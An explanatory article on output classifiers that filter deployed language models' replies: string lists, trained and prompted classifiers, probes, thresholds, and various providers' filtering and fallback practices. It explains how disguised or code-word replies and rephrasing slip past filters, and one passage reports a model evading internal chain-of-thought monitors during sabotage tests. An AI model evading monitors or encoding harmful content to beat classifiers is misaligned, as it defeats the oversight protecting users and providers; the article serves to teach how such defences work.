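# Output classifiers on deployed language models, and why they miss harm that is never spelled out

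## What is an output classifier?

An output classifier is a separate program that reads the text a language model has written and estimates whether it is harmful. Companies that offer language models to the public, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, run these classifiers alongside the models and stop a reply when the estimate is too high. The classifier takes no part in the conversation and produces only a verdict or a number. The model it checks is called the guarded model.

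What counts as harmful depends on the provider and the product. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* names hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as its four main categories. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built for the narrower purpose of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Harm is easier for a classifier to detect when a reply states it in plain words than when the reply conveys the same meaning in other words. Suppose a language model hosts a party game in which it must not reveal the secret word, "lemon", however the guests ask. The organiser puts a filter between the model and the guests to stop any reply that gives the word away. "The word is lemon" is easy to catch. "The sour yellow fruit" also gives the word away, and so does "the blue box" if a guest and the model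 have agreed beforehand that this phrase means lemon.

### Where a provider can check a message

Suppose a guest types "Give me a hint" into the app that runs the game. The app's developer probably did not build the language model, so the app sends the guest's message and the developer's instructions about the secret word to a provider's servers. The model there reads both and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The servers send the reply back to the app, which displays it.

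An input classifier scores the prompt. An output classifier scores the reply and reads nothing else, while an exchange classifier scores the reply but also reads the prompt that led to it. The provider can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, instead of the text. Most production systems put one filter before the model and another after it, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), and each filter requires running a separate guard model over the text.

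Chat products usually stream a reply, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing, so an output classifier often has to judge half a sentence. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to give a new score after every token. The score estimates, from the text so far, whether the whole reply will turn out harmful, and the stream stops if the score gets too high. By then, the user may already have read part of the reply. When a user may be breaking OpenAI's rules, the company can instead delay the reply while it runs further checks, and show none of it if a check fails.

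All of this happens upstream, on the provider's servers, before any text reaches the developer's app or the user. The developer usually cannot inspect the classifier and often cannot remove it. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that run on every prompt and reply of its Gemini models, and that no developer can change or turn off. Google does let developers adjust other filters that run upstream, such as those for harassment and hate speech. Developers can also add their own filters inside the app, but they cannot recover a reply that the provider has withheld. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine gets only the filters they install.

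### Refusal training, and why providers add a filter

Providers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the model, while an external classifier does not. Google's *Safety and content filters* compares the company's filters to a barrier and notes that the model gets no feedback when a filter blocks its reply. Developers can tell which one stopped a reply. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier ends the reply with a special code.

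Output classifiers are useful because refusal training can fail. Google warns developers that a model tuned for safety can still produce harmful text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough to be a sufficient defence.

OpenAI ran tests much like the lemon game, described in its *Technical Report* (2025). Researchers instructed several models not to output a certain phrase, such as "access granted", and then tried to trick them into it. When the rule was in the system message, which takes priority over the user's instructions, gpt-oss-120b followed it in 91.2% of tests and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in 79.3%. The tests measure how well a model follows an instruction, which is closely related to refusal training but not the same. Still, a plain text search of the replies would have stopped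 every verbatim leak.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should prevent. Sharma and colleagues tried a large set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on a Claude model that had refusal training but no classifiers, and 86% of them succeeded. When classifiers checked the prompt and the reply, fewer than 5% succeeded. The researchers had already discarded attempts that failed against a model without refusal training, so the 86% is not the failure rate for ordinary harmful requests. Refusal training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still runs classifiers in addition to refusal training.

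Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. In the party game, a universal jailbreak would be a way of asking that gets the secret whatever word the organiser picks. Breadth matters because a dangerous technical project needs many correct answers, and a novice cannot tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by modelling a project as a chain of independent steps. If a jailbreak gets a full answer to 60% of questions, the chance of getting ten full answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker can try again, so the model only roughly explains why a partial jailbreak is much less useful than a universal one.

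Companies use red teaming to find such weaknesses before other people do. They pay or invite people to try to defeat a safeguard. For instance, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak.

Even when an output classifier performs well, there are two reasons to keep refusal training. First, the guarded model has the whole conversation in front of it. It cannot write "the blue box" in place of "lemon" without having processed the agreement to do so, which means training can act at a point where the hidden meaning is available. An output classifier gets only the finished phrase. Second, one layer can stop attacks that the other misses. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this defence in depth. If refusal training and the classifier each fail on 10% of attacks, and the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both,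 the figure is still 10%. The benefit of layering therefore depends on how different the layers' weaknesses are.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden strings. Microsoft lets developers list terms, or patterns that match several spellings of a term, and check prompts and replies against them. It also supplies a ready-made list of English profanity. A list containing "lemon" always blocks "The word is lemon", takes very little computation to run, and makes it clear why a reply was blocked. But it misses "the sour yellow fruit". If the organiser added "sour" and "yellow" to the list, the filter would also block remarks about sour milk or a yellow raincoat.

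A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. As OpenAI describes the traditional method, people collect thousands of texts and label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. Training then adjusts the classifier until its verdicts match the labels. Training doesn't use the text of the policy, so the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. For the party game, the organiser would collect replies that give the lemon away, by name or by description, and replies that do not. A classifier trained well on these catches both "lemon" and "the sour yellow fruit", and it should catch descriptions that were not in the examples. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but if the organiser changes the secret word to "plum", they have to gather new examples and train it again.

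Many trained classifiers are now language models. Sharma and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning Claude models, which means training them further on one narrow task.

A provider can also prompt a language model to judge the reply, for example with "Does this reply give away the word lemon?" Changing the secret word then takes one edit to the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. They take a written policy and a piece of text, and return a verdict and the reasoning behind it.

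This flexibility takes a lot of computing. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service, and OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a prompted judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard. In an internal test with several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking.

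The remaining kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations instead of its text. The guarded model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. It needs access to the model's internals, so in practice the provider has to run it. Probes are appealing because they use information from inside the model, which *Safety Beyond the Interface* argues external filters lack.

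Providers combine these kinds. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant traffic and passes only that to a slower reasoning model, an arrangement called a cascade.

A guest writes, "From now on, call the secret word the blue box", and some turns later the model replies, "You should guess the blue box." Both the string list and the trained output classifier miss this. More training of the same sort would not help the classifier, because nothing in the reply itself points to a lemon. A person or a prompted language model that saw only the reply would miss it too.

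Both "the sour yellow fruit" and "the blue box" are disguised outputs, replies whose harmful meaning is carried by substitutes, codes or allusions. Anyone who knows about fruit can work out the description, but only someone who has read the agreement can understand the code. The problem also occurs outside party games. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some disguised replies cannot be interpreted without the prompt, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a reply which looks harmless alone is easier to recognise when a classifier reads it with its prompt. An exchange classifier reads the agreement along with the reply. A probe reads the activations of a model that has processed the agreement, so those activations may contain the information needed to interpret the code, but whether a given probe picks it up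 has to be tested.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A string list either matches or does not. The other kinds of filter can give a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the provider sets a threshold above which the filter acts. Google computes two scores for each category of harm, one for how likely a text is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be, and a text can be high on one and low on the other. A single score is enough for the party game. Here are five replies with invented scores from a trained output classifier:

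| Reply | Gives the word away? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The word is lemon." | Yes | 0.98 |
| "It's the sour yellow fruit." | Yes | 0.80 |
| "You should guess the blue box." | Yes, by agreement | 0.02 |
| "Bananas are yellow, but they're sweet." | No | 0.60 |
| "No more hints until after the cake." | No | 0.03 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks the first two replies, which are true positives: it flagged them and they did give the word away. It also blocks the banana remark, a false positive. Two rates sum this up:

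- true positive rate = harmful replies flagged ÷ all harmful replies
- false positive rate = harmless replies flagged ÷ all harmless replies

Here the true positive rate is 2/3 and the false positive rate is 1/2. At a threshold of 0.7, the banana remark gets through, so the false positive rate falls to zero while the true positive rate stays at 2/3. At 0.9, the remark about the sour yellow fruit also gets through, and the true positive rate drops to 1/3.

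Changing the threshold on a real classifier rarely reduces one kind of error without increasing the other, as the step from 0.5 to 0.7 did, so a provider has to decide how many false positives to accept. Sharma and colleagues first capped the increase in false positives over the unguarded system, allowing at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within that cap and similar ones for other data. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of false positives and missed attacks, giving the most weight to false positives on harmless traffic unrelated to cyberattacks.

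The organiser could catch the blue box reply, which scores 0.02, only by setting the threshold so low that the filter would also block the remark about the cake and everything else in the table.

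## Which filters do the large providers run, and what happens when one fires?

The organiser of the lemon game had one classifier and one threshold, so any reply with a misleading score led straight to an error. OpenAI and Anthropic run cascades on their most capable models, in which the system blocks nothing until a second filter has checked what the first one flagged. The first filter can therefore use a low threshold and flag too much. The extra flags take computing time and may cause a short delay, but they don't by themselves stop a harmless user from getting an answer.

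The two companies differ more in how they respond to a confirmed flag. OpenAI stops the reply, while Anthropic usually has a less capable model answer instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also used a safeguard to make some answers worse without telling the user.

### OpenAI stops the reply

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the filters on three models that the company released in July 2026: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Every conversation with these models goes through a topic classifier, which estimates whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the fields in which OpenAI rates the models' dangerous capabilities as high. Because the classifier doesn't judge harm, a student's question about how vaccines work may also go on to the second stage. In that stage, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety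 reasoner, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, identifies which kind of threat the reply belongs to, if any, and blocks the reply if the risk is high.

OpenAI also runs probes, which it calls activation classifiers, on Sol and Terra while they write. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the reply ends there. Otherwise, the stream resumes. In the party game, a guest might see "You should guess the" and then nothing for a moment. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the probes separately for each one.

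OpenAI measured the topic classifier and safety reasoner together on cases it chose for being difficult, some from real traffic and some synthetic, so the results don't describe ordinary traffic. In biology, the true positive rates were 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for replies and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, they were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" counts a case as caught when either the prompt or the reply sets off the filter, which seems likely, checking prompts as well as replies halved the misses in biology but hardly changed them in cybersecurity. OpenAI lists no false positive rates beside these figures.

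For its biology safeguards, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same attacks.

A user whose prompt triggers the filters can retry it on a less capable model, in ChatGPT or in the coding tool Codex. OpenAI offers this because Sol's strict cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Repeated flags can also lead OpenAI to restrict the account.

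The pairing of a topic filter with a reasoning model dates from OpenAI's 2025 biology monitor. In June of that year, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards as its models approached its "high" threshold for biological capability. For GPT-5.6, the design also covers cybersecurity and adds probes to the older topic classifiers. If any probe or classifier flags a conversation, the conversation goes to the reasoning model, called the safety reasoner.

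GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates as critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still lists classifiers among the production safeguards, but much of the new work concerns the model's actions. A monitor now covers all use of Astra with tools and checks for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, whatever the user wanted.

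OpenAI modelled this monitor on one it runs internally. The internal monitor reads Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity. The monitor therefore depends on what Astra writes there, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found less misbehaviour from Astra than from Sol when nobody was pushing it to evade anything.

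OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Even for ordinary users, the standard release refuses advanced cybersecurity work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Anthropic hands the request to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Fable 5 has more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model but is available only to vetted organisations. When one of the new classifiers fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. Anthropic considers this fallback a much better experience for the user than a refusal. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallbacks.

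Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 in which a probe reads the activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The filter combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block. Fable 5 also keeps the narrower classifiers that Anthropic already used on its recent frontier models to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

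What the user sees after a flag depends on the product:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the switch to Opus is automatic and a notice names the model that handled the request.
- In the Messages API, which developers use to build their own products, the default is a block. The response gives a reason and a category. Developers can resend the request to another model themselves, or have Anthropic's servers do it.
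- Some other Claude interfaces always fall back. They record the switch as an event in the session, and nobody can turn it off.

A filter can be useful even if it fires partway through a task. In ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to develop attacks on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns (steps in the task) out of a possible 300. The model did some of the work before the filter stopped it. Straightforward attempts like these are easier to catch than attempts by someone trying to hide what they are doing.

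Fallback is safe only if the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help either. Anthropic's tests suggest that this depends on the task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known software flaw from a description, the scores were much closer, at 83.8% and 78.1%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the ability to exploit a browser flaw, but little of the ability to reproduce a known software flaw.

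Anthropic at first sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. By August, it was sending flagged requests to the newer Opus 5, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a more precise classifier that lets through many more harmless questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, because the same answer could help someone develop a medicine or a weapon.

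Anthropic still offers one model with two levels of safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic chooses each fallback model based on its capabilities in the field, rather than simply using the newest one available.

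Both companies relax their filters for people they have vetted. A security team testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may send identical requests, and no classifier can distinguish them by the text alone. Anthropic's verification programmes give approved organisations access to Mythos. OpenAI's equivalents allow more dual-use help on its mainline models, but monitoring continues and the most dangerous categories stay blocked.

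### The dispute over invisible safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against using it to develop frontier language models. The safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without similar protections. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but relying on the ban alone would have benefited the companies most willing to break it.

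Users would not have known when this safeguard was active. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the original wording, which ruled out both a notice and a fallback to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, using a steering vector (numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

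The plan drew immediate criticism. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports the concern that the plan would obstruct academic researchers who benchmark the model or study AI in the public interest. A researcher whose prompts triggered the safeguard would be measuring a weakened model without knowing it. Critics also argued that secret interventions made it hard to trust any Anthropic release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned".

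In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert objected to the hidden safeguard as damaging. He also found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run them and was consistent in doing so.

The argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible one is easier to probe. Someone who gets a notice every time a classifier fires can reword the request until the notices stop. If the answers merely get worse, it is much harder to tell whether the new wording worked. But harmless users lose the same information, so they can't report false positives and may spend hours looking for a mistake in their own work. Although the hidden safeguard affected only 0.03% of traffic, no user who got a disappointing answer could rule out that it was the cause.

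Late on the Wednesday, the day after the launch, Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. Requests for help with frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity requests did. The company revised its system card on 11 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it told WIRED in a statement that Tech Jack Solutions quotes. Before the change, iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported that the hidden safeguard triggered no fallback. That report and the original wording both conflict with Tech Jack Solutions' description of the earlier safeguard as a silent switch to Opus 4.8.

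### Filters that developers can adjust

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models that other companies build into their products. Because a hospital's app and a children's game need different limits, these providers leave more of the filter settings to the developer. Google, for example, lets developers set how likely harm must be before one of Gemini's adjustable filters blocks content. When a filter blocks a reply, Gemini's API withholds the text and returns a code that marks a safety block.

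Microsoft's Azure service grades text by severity in each of its four main categories and by default blocks anything at medium severity or above. Developers can make the filters stricter themselves, but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off completely. A flagged prompt returns an error, and a flagged reply ends with a code for content filtering. Developers who want faster streaming can choose a mode that displays text immediately and checks it slightly later, so users may see some harmful text before the filter stops the rest.

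Amazon's Bedrock service has a similar feature called Guardrails. Developers set the filter strength for each category, list forbidden words, and describe in ordinary language any topics the model should avoid. They also write the message users see in place of a blocked prompt or reply. The organiser of the lemon game could use the topic setting to forbid descriptions of lemons, and have the app display "Nice try!" whenever the filter fired.

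Developers who run a model on their own machines can also download a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The guard model returns a verdict, and the developer's own software then blocks the reply, replaces it, sends it to a person for review, or only logs it.

### Keyword lists in China

Under China's guidance for public chatbots, providers should keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The library has to cover 17 risks, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk, such as inciting subversion of state power, and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published this guidance in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003, which preceded the national standard GB/T 45654-2025.

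The document also calls for classifiers, which must cover all 31 risks it lists, including commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. Providers use keywords and classifiers to clean training data and check what users type, and they also use classifiers to help assess the text a model generates. Even with 10,000 keywords, protection against paraphrase has to come mainly from the classifiers and the model's own training.

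TC260-003 sets unusually specific thresholds for suspending users. Someone who enters illegal or harmful content three times in a row, or five times in one day, should temporarily lose access to the service. OpenAI can also restrict or suspend accounts, but its thresholds vary by product and it doesn't publish a fixed count.

### What the user gets instead of the reply

Stopping a reply midway can be too late, but holding back every reply until a check finishes delays all users, the great majority of whom asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI pauses only the replies that a probe flags as suspicious. This depends on the probe flagging them in time, and if it misses a disguised reply, the second check never runs.

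Blocks are especially disruptive when a model is working through a long task on its own. A person in a chat can rephrase a question, but a program that receives an unexpected error may abandon hours of work. With fallback, a weaker model can continue the task, although it may do it less well. Developers who use Fable 5 through the Messages API have to set up fallback or opt in to it.

| Provider and service | What the filters read | When they check | What happens on a flag |
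|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Prompts, replies and activations | While the model writes | The stream pauses for a second check; confirmed harm ends the reply, and the user can retry on a weaker model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | Prompts and replies | In real time | The system blocks high-risk replies |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (added monitor) | The model's behaviour when it uses tools | During deployment | In the internal version, a security response can interrupt the activity |
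| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 in apps | Activations on all traffic, then suspicious exchanges (cybersecurity) | During the conversation | An Opus model answers, and a notice names it |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 in the Messages API | The same | The same | A block with a reason and category; fallback is optional |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts and replies | Before and after the model writes | The API withholds the text and returns a safety code |
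| Microsoft, Azure | Prompts and replies | Before display, or slightly after it in the faster mode | An error for a prompt; a reply ends with a filtering code |
| Amazon, Bedrock Guardrails | Prompts and replies | Before and after the model writes | The user sees a message written by the developer |
| Chinese public services, under TC260-003 | Prompts | When the user enters them | Refusal, and suspension after repeated violations |

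## How does a classifier catch harm written in plain words?

The simplest way is to search for the words. At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot couldn't write the name "David Mayer", apparently because of a filter of this kind. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the reply broke off with the error "I'm unable to produce a response", and that users had to open a new chat to continue.

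Users soon worked out roughly how the filter behaved. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the name set off the error anywhere in a prompt, even midway through a conversation. Asking for the name in riddles also failed, which suggests that the filter checked replies too. But the filter matched the name literally. *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"* (Felton, 2024) found that ChatGPT would write "David Meyer" and other spellings.

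Literal matching doesn't distinguish one David Mayer from another. One was a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at the age of 94. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* describes how he had already faced years of frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to the error, only that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection.

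OpenAI fixed the problem within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still ended the chat. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of bribery, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor about whom it had invented a harassment scandal. The AI Incident Database attributes the errors to hard-coded filters meant to prevent defamation. In a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, the journalist Benj Edwards traced the filter to April 2023 and the dispute with Hood, although the article itself treats such explanations as speculation. People can ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate or excessive information about them out of ChatGPT's replies, according to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. But Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor whose name was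 also blocked, said he had not made such a request.

Blocking a name is an easy way to stop a model from repeating a false claim about someone in Hood's position. But it also blocks every true and harmless sentence that contains the name, and it misses the claim when the model writes "the Australian mayor who was arrested for bribery" instead.

Larger comparisons find that filters both miss harmful text and remove harmless text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared guard models with the filters that developers use to clean training text, several of which are word lists. One list, from Shutterstock, scored between 0.25 and 0.50 for agreement with three guard models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The filters missed harm related to privacy, intellectual property and politics, subjects with no small set of telltale words. Earlier research cited in the paper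 found that such lists removed sex educators' writing. Disagreement alone doesn't prove the lists wrong, since guard models also make mistakes.

### Why plain words are the easiest to catch

A trained classifier weighs all the words in a reply instead of matching one string. A very simple version shows why plain wording gives it much more evidence.

Suppose that 1 reply in 100 gives the lemon away. Before the classifier reads anything, the odds are 1 to 99. For each word, it has learned how many times more common the word is in replies that give the lemon away than in other replies, and it multiplies the odds by that number. If "lemon" appears in half of the replies that give it away and in 1 in 10,000 of the others, its multiplier is 5,000. Let "sour" have a multiplier of 10, "yellow" 5 and "fruit" 8, and let the phrase "You should guess" have 2. The classifier then turns the odds into a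 probability by dividing them by one plus the odds:

- "The word is lemon": 1/99 × 5,000 ≈ 50.5, or 98%
- "It's the sour yellow fruit": 1/99 × 10 × 5 × 8 ≈ 4.0, or 80%
- "You should guess the blue box": 1/99 × 2 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

These invented multipliers reproduce the scores in the party game's table. One plain word is enough to settle the first reply. The description depends on several weaker clues that also appear in remarks about milk or raincoats. Without "yellow", its probability drops to 45%, and a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. The agreed code contains almost no clues to multiply.

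A real classifier built from a language model can use the words around "lemon", so it can in principle tell a leak from a shopping list. But single words still cause mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a trained guard model, lists harmless prompts that the model flagged because they used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively. Researchers check for this weakness with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a Python process?", which is an ordinary programming question.

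Much of the problem comes from the training examples. If every example that mentions "chlorine gas" is labelled "unsafe", a classifier can get them all right by learning the phrase, and it will then block historians and safety officers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier, addresses this by pairing harmful prompts with harmless twins on the same topic. The pool contains 155,769 twins, each of which takes one of nine approaches, such as legal, historical or clinical, and refers to real statutes, cases or datasets. Once "chlorine gas" is about as common in the harmless examples as in the harmful ones, its multiplier falls towards 1. The classifier then has to learn whether the text helps someone do harm, because that still separates the two groups.

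Plain instructions for doing harm remain the easiest case even then. They contain the vocabulary, and they also contain the steps.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published at the start of 2025, used the same contrast between harmful and harmless examples. The company's researchers wrote rules and had language models produce the examples, rather than collecting real conversations and labeling them by hand.

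The rules form a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution about chemical weapons. Its forbidden topics include acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

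The allowed list is longer. Besides school chemistry and household cleaners, it includes phishing scams and fake IDs. Those are harmful, but this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons, and reacting to every crime would make it worse at that. Other entries use words from the forbidden list in harmless contexts, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. A classifier that had only learned to react to "purify" or "release system" would get these wrong.

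A language model then writes prompts covering all the categories, along with harmful and harmless replies to them. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write half of the examples. Another model removed any refusals that slipped in, since a refusal labelled "harmful" would have taught the classifier to block safe replies.

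The next step, augmentation, makes many versions of each example. Software translates it, paraphrases it, changes the instructions around it or rewrites it in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes doing several of these at once. The meaning and label stay the same. In the party game, the organiser would add "Das Wort ist Zitrone" and "It's the sour yellow fruit" to "The word is lemon", all labelled as leaks. No word appears in all three, so the classifier does better by using their meaning. It can do this because it starts out as a language model, which has already learned a good deal about which phrases mean the same thing. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, classifiers generally became more robust with more kinds of transformation, more training data or larger models.

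Augmentation can't help with a code such as "the blue box", so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced this arrangement with exchange classifiers.

For some versions, the researchers also used automated red teaming. They gave a language model descriptions of known kinds of jailbreak and had it write new attacks, first as an outline of a conversation and then in full. Many of these attacks got a reply that was harmful in some way but didn't answer the question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. So the researchers kept only attacks whose replies overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer. They added a nearly equal number of innocent questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and innocent questions together made up less than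 2% of the training examples. The classifiers in the bug bounty were trained with this extra data. The later chemical-weapons classifiers were not, because the innocent questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the boundary between allowed and forbidden content less clear.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Claude models on the examples and on harmless text from contractors. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, they started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained, the first stage of learning from large amounts of text. Starting from the finished assistant gave worse results. Sharma and colleagues suspect that safety training gives an assistant a broader definition of harm, for instance one that treats all talk of explosives as dangerous, and that this interferes with narrower rules.

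The harmless rules help the classifiers catch harmful text. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples based on these rules to the contractors' pool improved robustness by over 40%. Such examples help because they lower the scores of harmless text, which allows a lower threshold. In the party game, the harmless remark about bananas scored 0.60, so the organiser could not set the threshold below that without blocking it. If more examples of this sort brought its score down to 0.10, the organiser could lower the threshold to 0.2 and catch vaguer hints without blocking more harmless remarks.

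### Scoring a reply before it is finished

Some developers check streamed replies with a classifier trained on complete ones, treating each fragment as if it were finished. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) criticises this practice. Sharma and colleagues instead trained their classifier to judge unfinished text.

Suppose a reply has T tokens, and let y be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After each token t, the classifier outputs pₜ, its estimate of the probability that y is 1. A small layer on top of the language model, called a value head, produces a raw number zₜ, and the formula pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−zₜ)) turns it into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the classifier to make this loss as small as possible:

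**loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, …, T**

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −ln pₜ for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is close to zero when the estimate is right and very large when the estimate is confidently wrong. The next-token loss measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Including it helps keep the model from overfitting the labels, and λ sets its weight.

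Training gives every position in a reply the label of the whole reply. In the harmful reply "The word is lemon", this pushes the score towards 1 even at "The", which is harmless by itself. Harmless replies that begin with "The" push the score there towards 0. If a fraction q of the replies with a certain beginning are harmful, the average loss for a score p at that point is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. The score therefore estimates how often a reply that starts this way turns out to be harmful.

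Here are two replies with the same first three words and invented scores. The classifier gives a score after each word, treating a word as one token:

| Text so far | Score pₜ | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The word is… after "word" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The word is… after "is" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The word is lemon | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The word is secret | 0.04 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the filter stops the first reply at "lemon" and lets the second one finish. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops both after "is". Stopping the second reply is a false positive. The guest would have read "The word is secret", which would have scored low once complete, but the filter stops the reply before the model writes "secret".

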